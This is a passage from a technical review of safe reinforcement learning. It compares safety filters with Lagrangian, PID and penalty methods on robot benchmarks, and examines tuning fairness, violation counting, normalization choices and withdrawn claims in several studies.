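Under the loose limit, the ordinary update achieved 15% to 32% lower return than the fixed multiplier, and PID achieved 6% to 45% lower return, partly because the fixed multiplier exceeded the limit on three of the four robots. On HalfCheetah, the fixed multiplier had the highest return and the lowest cost, although its results varied widely between seeds.

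Under the tight cost limit of 25, the fixed multiplier was a poor baseline for comparison. Its cost was far below the limit, and its return was usually lower than with automatic updates, which brought cost close to the limit. Spoor and colleagues note that results that miss the limit still lie close to the curve of return against cost. They also describe results as highly sensitive to λ, so a fixed value that is slightly off can produce the wrong trade-off between return and cost.

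Among methods whose average cost met the limit, the ordinary update did best in four of the eight cases, PID in three and the fixed multiplier in one. For the point robot's Goal task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues name no best method. They conclude that no update rule is consistently best and recommend testing each task at several limits, such as 20 and 150 for circling. They tried only one set of PID constants, with no derivative term. K_I was 350 times smaller than the ordinary update's step size, which does the same job, so the two updates differed in speed as well as form.

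These results don't establish how a multiplier performs under a state-wise constraint, because the lowest limit that Spoor and colleagues recommend is 5, while a filter is designed to meet a limit of zero.

### Why a budget of zero is a hard case

Comparisons with filters often set the cost budget to zero, as Zhao and colleagues did in Safety Gym. Because cost is never negative, the ordinary update can then raise the multiplier λ but never lower it.

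The table shows λ over seven batches of episodes, starting from 0.5 with a step size of 0.01. For simplicity, the costs are the same in every column, although in real training they would change with λ. The last column adds a proportional term with K_P = 0.02.

| Batch | Average cost per episode | λ, budget 10 | λ, budget 0 | λ, budget 0 with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
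| 2 | 12 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

With a budget of 10, λ falls once cost drops below 10, and the agent can go back to improving its return. With a budget of zero, a batch without violations only leaves λ unchanged, so the increase from the new violations in batch 6 is permanent. An agent that explores at random will probably still violate the constraint occasionally late in training, so λ keeps rising.

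A large multiplier λ makes training unstable, as Zhang, So and colleagues explain, because the gradient that changes the policy grows in proportion to λ whenever the agent violates the constraint, so the updates become large and erratic. The rescaling that Spoor and colleagues used prevents the updates from growing, but it gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ), which still shrinks towards zero as λ grows. Either way, the agent may end up with few violations but almost no return, as the PPO-Lagrangian agent of Ganai and colleagues did.

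When the cost budget is zero, PID control solves only part of the problem. The proportional term vanishes when cost reaches zero, so λ can come down from a peak, but the integral term can't fall. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) describes another remedy, which resets λ to zero once cost is below the budget by some margin. Cost can't go below a budget of zero, so the reset never happens.

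A tiny positive budget is nearly as awkward as a budget of zero, because λ falls much more slowly than it rises. If the budget is 0.01 violating steps per episode and the step size is 0.01, a batch that averages one violating step per episode raises λ by 0.0099. A batch with no violations lowers it by only 0.0001, so it takes 99 such batches to undo the increase.

Cost-based learning doesn't have to use a multiplier, however. Zhang, So and colleagues train a policy to minimize

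max(worst violation, target return − actual return),

and then look for the highest target at which this quantity is no greater than zero. The target is added to the objective instead of multiplying it, so it doesn't inflate the gradient. With the same settings on all eight tasks, close to 100% of the robots stayed safe, and they did the task much better than the most cautious baselines. The method learns from a signed measure of how close each robot is to a violation, which is more informative than a 0/1 cost. Still, its success suggests that PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero is a weak representative of cost-based methods.

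### A penalty ten times larger

A fixed penalty weight can't keep rising during training as a Lagrange multiplier can, but its value matters just as much. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron retrained their penalty baseline with one tenth and ten times the original weight. The table gives the return, with the unsafe share in brackets. The unsafe share is the percentage of episodes that violated a protected constraint or, for the two running robots, the percentage of violating steps.

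| Task | Weight × 0.1 | Original weight | Weight × 10 | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, hold position | 138 (26) | 118 (6) | 135 (0) | 136 (0) |
| CartPole, track path | 139 (56) | 136 (1) | 135 (0) | 136 (0) |
| 2D quadrotor, hold position | 218 (0) | 215 (0) | 121 (0) | 218 (0) |
| 2D quadrotor, track path | 217 (0) | 209 (0) | 116 (1) | 214 (0) |
| 3D quadrotor, hold position | 219 (0) | 214 (0) | 107 (3) | 223 (0) |
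| 3D quadrotor, track path | 205 (0) | 192 (0) | 75 (0) | 213 (0) |
| Walker | 2,882 (0) | 2,697 (0) | 902 (0) | 2,540 (2.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,952 (0) | 2,751 (0) | 2,457 (0) | 2,710 (0) |

The heaviest penalty made CartPole safe with almost no loss of return, but it cut the return on 3D path tracking from 192 to 75. The lightest penalty suited the quadrotors and running robots but left CartPole unsafe in 26% and 56% of episodes. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron conclude that a cost-based method needs a different weight for each task, whereas the filtered agent used the same learning settings, such as the penalty on its corrections, for all of them.

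The same figures also show that much of the filter's apparent advantage in return over the penalty came from the choice of penalty weight. With the best of the three weights for each task, the penalty came within a point of the filter's return on CartPole, matched or beat it on the 2D quadrotor, and beat it on both running robots, all without an unsafe episode or violating step. It trailed only on the 3D quadrotor, by 4 and 8 points, where the filtered agent could break limits that had no barrier condition. This comparison favors the penalty because it uses weights picked after the results were known. The table also doesn't show whether the lighter penalty kept the quadrotors within the limits that had no barrier condition.

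### Whether both sides had equal tuning

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron concede that a filter shifts the tuning to the barrier conditions and margins rather than removing it, and they chose both separately for each task. They argue that, in return, the designer states explicitly which constraints the filter enforces and can certify the result. The results depended far more on whether the margin adapted during training than on the decay rate η. Changing η on the running robots changed the return by at most 330 and the share of violating steps by less than half a percentage point.

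The paper states that every method used tuned settings, but it reports a sweep only for the penalty. The multiplier was tested with only one budget, 1%, and the list of settings omits its starting value and step size. The agent exceeded that budget while training on 2D path tracking, which may mean that the multiplier rose too slowly for such a short run.

In the earlier comparisons, the filters received more attention than the baselines. Zhao and colleagues experimented with the design of their filter but kept Safety Gym's default settings for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, except for the budget. Oh and colleagues tuned the threshold of their value-based filter but gave CPO a smaller network than the filtered agents.

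Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, report tuning more fully for both their method and the baselines. Their method, DGPPO, learns a barrier function and trains the policy to satisfy it, without a filter to correct actions. The baselines included penalties with several weights, a penalty that grew during training, and Lagrangian methods with two starting values and a larger step size. Every method ran for the same number of updates, enough for all to converge. DGPPO collects twice as much data per update as the baselines, so they also tested baselines with twice the data.

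DGPPO worked about equally well with any decay rate strictly between 0 and 1, but a rate of 1.2, which breaks the theory's conditions, made the policy unsafe. Replacing the learned barrier function with a simple hand-designed one lowered the share of safe robots by about 15%. With one set of hyperparameters, DGPPO had the best combination of safety and task performance in every environment, while the baselines' results depended heavily on their hyperparameters. This is good evidence that barrier conditions can make training less sensitive to tuning, but it doesn't show that a safety filter would do the same.

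Tuning cost-based methods thoroughly also takes many training runs. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 per task to trace each curve. On a real robot, each of those runs could add violations, and a fair count of training violations would include them, as well as any that occurred while choosing a filter's margin.

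## How counting and reporting change the result

Even when the methods are well tuned, which one appears safer can depend on which violations researchers choose to count, how they average them and when they end the test. In several published comparisons, a different choice would have changed the conclusion.

### Steps, episodes and the number of tests

In Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's path-following task with a cart and pole, the agent with a multiplier violated a constraint on 0.3% of steps but was unsafe in 9.6% of episodes over the same test runs. The violations were brief, averaging about 3% of the steps in an unsafe episode (0.3 divided by 9.6), so the per-step figure alone would make the method look almost safe.

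Counting steps can also make a filter look safer than it is. The shares of violating steps and unsafe episodes can differ even when there is only one constraint, but the study treats them as the same in that case, so its main results omit unsafe episodes for the two running robots. On HalfCheetah, the filter, the penalty and the multiplier all have 0.0% violating steps. In the certification tests, however, the filtered HalfCheetah policies were unsafe in 28% of episodes at the same margin. If each of those unsafe episodes had one violating step in 1,000, the overall share of violating steps would be 0.028%, which rounds to 0.0%. The penalty probably led to fewer unsafe episodes than the filter, since 8 of the 10 penalty-trained policies for the running robots passed the 5% certification test without a filter.

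A result of zero also depends on how many episodes the researchers ran. The main comparison tested five policies per task for 50 episodes each. If none of n episodes is unsafe, the true risk p could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If an agent has no violations in n test episodes, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/n, or 1.2% for n = 250. The filtered SAC agents had no unsafe episodes on 2D path tracking in the main comparison, but when Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron ran another 200 episodes per policy, 0.4% were unsafe, or 4 in 1,000. The paper's statement that no episode violated a protected constraint therefore holds only for the first, smaller test. Showing that a risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation, far more than most of these studies ran.

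### One failed run among five

Averaging over training runs can hide a complete failure in one of them. When Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron trained the critic on executed actions in CartPole path tracking, four of the five runs reached a return of about 136, matching the standard version's mean, but the fifth stalled at 31. The resulting mean of 115 could be mistaken for a moderate loss in every run. Averaging also gives an unsafe rate of 18% of episodes, although the stalled run's policy was unsafe in 92% and the other four in none.

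For this reason, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron report the worst run alongside the mean in that test. Their main results give only means and standard deviations, and two of the entries for cost-based methods probably hide similar failures.

On CartPole, when the task was to hold a position, the penalty's return had a mean of 118 and a standard deviation of 41. Four runs at about 136 and one at about 45 would produce these figures. If that is what happened, the penalty's 18-point deficit against the filter came from a single bad run. That would also explain why, in the test of penalty weights, the original weight earned less on this task than weights a tenth as large and ten times as large.

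On CartPole path tracking, the multiplier's policies were unsafe in an average of 9.6% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 13.8 percentage points across the five policies. The largest of several non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares divided by their sum, so the worst policy must have been unsafe in at least a quarter of its episodes. The multiplier seems to have worked well in some runs and badly in others. An engineer can deal with this by testing several policies and keeping a good one, which wouldn't fix a method that is slightly unsafe every time.

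Readers can make these inferences only because the paper reports standard deviations. GUARD averages two runs and gives no measure of spread, so one failed run could halve a published return and readers couldn't tell.

### GUARD's two opposite summaries

In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues draw two contradictory conclusions about safety. In their overview of the results, they write that the two safety layers "can perform better at cost reduction" than CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods. Later in the same section, they rank the Lagrangian methods safest, the CPO-based methods second and the safety layers last.

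The two conclusions rest on different summaries of the data, which might explain the conflict. The overview refers to the unadjusted results, while the ranking uses a normalized cost:

normalized cost = the algorithm's cost / TRPO's cost on the same suite.

Zhao and colleagues then average this number over the algorithms in each category. They count TRPO-Lagrangian, FAC and IPO as Lagrangian methods and CPO and PCPO as CPO-based methods, and they put the ordinary safety layer and USL in the third category.

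Normalizing can't change the order of the algorithms on any one suite, because it divides all their costs by the same number. It can affect an average over several robots, because one very large ratio may outweigh all the others. On the Goal task with fixed hazards, the ordinary safety layer's cost averages 1.27 times TRPO's over the nine robots, but 0.71 times without the ant.

The table shows how each category's normalized cost on this task depends on the choice of robots. The averages are calculated from GUARD's published results.

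| Robots included | Lagrangian methods | CPO and PCPO | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| All except the ant | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Point robot and ant | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Drone and three-joint arm | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Zhao and colleagues based their ranking on four suites, in which the point robot and the ant each faced fixed hazards and ghosts. Half of the suites therefore used the robot on which the ordinary safety layer did worst. If they had used the drone and the three-joint arm instead, the safety layers would have ranked first.

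Averaging over algorithms adds another distortion. On the ant, the ordinary layer's cost was 5.8 times TRPO's and USL's was 1.2 times, so the category average of 3.5 describes neither well. IPO similarly raises the Lagrangian average.

These choices exaggerate the gap between the categories but don't change their order. The order is the same without the ant, and also when the average uses raw costs instead of normalized ones (5.4 for the Lagrangian methods, 8.6 for CPO and PCPO, and 9.7 for the layers). Across all 45 of GUARD's suites, a Lagrangian method had the lowest final cost in 38, a safety layer in 4, and CPO or PCPO in 3. The Lagrangian category has one more algorithm than each of the others, but TRPO-Lagrangian alone was lowest in 26 suites. The ordinary safety layer had a lower cost than TRPO-Lagrangian in 8 suites, and USL did in 3.

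The claim that safety layers reduce cost better is therefore wrong for GUARD as a whole. It holds for three of the five drone suites and one suite with the three-joint arm, where the ordinary layer had the lowest cost.

Zhao and colleagues cap GUARD's normalized return at 1, so an algorithm that exceeds TRPO's return gets the same score as TRPO. In the task with the three-joint arm and ghosts, PCPO's return was 126 and TRPO's was 95, but their normalized returns are equal.

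When some returns are negative, Zhao and colleagues first shift all of them above zero, relative to the lowest return in the experiment. On the Defense task with the point robot, TRPO earned 72, TRPO-Lagrangian −12 and IPO −330, which was the lowest. If the shift consists of subtracting the lowest return, TRPO-Lagrangian's score is

(−12 + 330) / (72 + 330) = 0.79.

If the experiment had not included IPO and FAC, the same TRPO-Lagrangian agent would have scored 0.54. Adding a very bad algorithm to the comparison makes the others appear to lose less return.

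### Unsafe starts, an impossible path and the withdrawn claims

In the first two versions of their paper, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron claimed that their filter reduced violations on quadrotor path tracking by 96.8% and eliminated them on CartPole. They later audited the study, repeated all of it and withdrew both claims.

The 96.8% came from a test that still had the two faulty Safe-Control-Gym settings. The suite had silently replaced the chosen starting states with its defaults, so many episodes were in violation before the agent acted. The quadrotor also could not follow the figure-eight path perfectly without breaking the speed limit 41% of the time. Respecting the limit would have made it fall behind, so a lower violation rate could simply mean that it was following the path badly.

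Even with safe starts and a path scaled by 0.7, the filter's percentage reduction on 3D path tracking depends on what is counted. Compared with plain SAC, the filter cuts the share of episodes that violate a protected constraint from 2.0% to zero, a 100% reduction, but raises the share of steps that violate any constraint from 12.2% to 12.6%, a 3% increase. A figure such as 96.8% means little without the two rates behind it and a list of the constraints they cover.

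The claim of zero violations on CartPole failed by a wider margin. When Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron evaluated the earlier version of the filtered PPO agent correctly, it violated constraints on about 14% of steps. The new paper again reports no protected violations on CartPole, but it trained the agents with a revised method, so this result doesn't support the original claim.

They withdrew three theoretical claims as well:

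- The earlier versions promised formal safety at every step with no loss of performance. The guarantee holds only when the filter uses no slack and the model's error stays within the margin, and on the running robots a margin large enough for certification cost most of the return.
- They claimed that the size of the margin predicts how well the filter works, across three orders of magnitude. In the new study, the same margin covered anywhere from 0.3% to 95% of prediction errors, depending on the policy.
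- They included safety theorems that treat the calibration data and the data from later use as interchangeable. Training changes the policy and so breaks this assumption. The calibration sets were also too small for the theorems to give a margin. To illustrate the problem, a margin of this kind that allows an error on only one step in 5,000 needs at least 4,999 recorded errors, because with fewer, even the largest is not known to be large enough.

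With the corrected starting states, every episode begins in the middle half of each permitted range. This makes the tasks easier for all the methods and may be one reason plain SAC seldom violated protected constraints on the 3D quadrotor. The certificates apply only to the starting states used in the tests, so they don't cover a quadrotor that starts close to a limit.

### Violations committed while building the filter

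The strongest argument for filters concerns violations during training, so it matters when counting begins. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron don't count any violations from before the filter had a model, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of these for 2D path tracking.

During the 200,000 training steps, the filtered agent committed about 1,100 violations, compared with 2,800 for the penalty and 4,900 for the multiplier. The filter's model also needed 20,000 steps of data from a trained SAC policy, and the count excludes violations in those steps. Plain SAC violated a constraint on 6.3% of steps in the final tests. At that rate, data collection would add about 1,300 violations and bring the filter's total to about 2,400, slightly below the penalty's. The true number may be higher because the policy that collected the data had large random changes added to its actions.

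The collecting policy also had to be trained. If that took another 200,000 steps at the same violation rate, it would add about 12,600 violations and bring the filter's total to around 15,000, three times the multiplier's.

That would be the right total for a team that trains a single policy on a real robot, but a team that reuses the model can divide the violations from building it among several policies. On these assumptions, the filter has fewer violations per policy than the multiplier once four policies share the model, and fewer than the penalty once nine do. In the study, one model per task served ten filtered policies, five trained with SAC and five with PPO.

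The same problem affects the study's clearest result in favour of filters, on the navigation task Point Circle 2. The model's data for this task came from a plain SAC agent that trained for 300,000 steps without protection and then ran for another 100,000. The finished SAC policies in the main comparison left the permitted square in every episode, so the agent that collected the data probably left it often too.

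Oh and colleagues leave out even more of the preparation. They trained their fallback policy for 2 million steps, which is 20 times the length of the Goal comparison and 13 times that of the Circle comparison. The rollout-based filter also simulates up to 100 further steps to check a proposed action, so 100,000 steps of training on Goal could involve as many as 10 million simulated steps. The step counts that support the claim of faster learning on Circle include neither the fallback policy's training nor the simulated steps.

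Oh and colleagues point out that a filter doesn't depend on the task, so one filter can serve any number of policies for the same robot and surroundings. Violations while training the filter also do no damage if they happen in a simulator. But a team with a simulator good enough to train the filter could train a CPO agent there too, and avoid most of CPO's early violations on the real robot. A comparison in which only the filter is trained in the simulator therefore overstates how much safer the filter makes training.

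GUARD uses a stricter convention, since its cost over training includes the safety layers' unprotected first third.

### When to stop training

On the Goal task of Oh and colleagues, the comparison between CPO and SAC depends on when training stops. CPO's policy looks much worse than SAC's after 100,000 steps because CPO learns more slowly, but it eventually earns as much reward.

Oh and colleagues mark CPO's converged results on their plots, and comparing methods after the same number of steps is reasonable when each step is hard to collect. But their step limit suits SAC far better than CPO, which needs a new batch of data for every policy update. With GUARD's batch size of 30,000 steps, CPO would complete only three updates in 100,000 steps, compared with the 200 updates used for GUARD's point robot.

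Stopping training after 100,000 steps understates CPO's final return, but it also understates how many violations CPO commits to reach that return. CPO already had the most violations of any method on Goal by then, and training it to convergence could only add to the total.

Training length may also have affected GUARD's results on the humanoid, which was trained for only a fifth as many steps as the ant and the walker. On the Goal task with fixed hazards, TRPO reached returns of 59 with the ant and 57 with the walker, but only 12 with the humanoid. Zhao and colleagues describe the published results as converged, but the low return suggests that the humanoid may still have been learning to walk. If so, TRPO-Lagrangian's poor trade-off on this robot may be a poor guide to how it would perform after longer training.

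### What a comparison should report

Readers could judge a comparison between filters and cost-based methods much more easily if it reported:

- both violating steps and unsafe episodes, with the number of test episodes and separate figures for protected and unprotected constraints;
- how many episodes start in violation, and how often the task itself requires one;
- the return and cost of each method on each task, before any normalization or averaging across robots;
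- the worst training run as well as the mean;
- the steps and violations that went into building the filter and tuning every method, and whether they took place in a simulator;
- return and total violations at a common number of steps and again after each method has converged.
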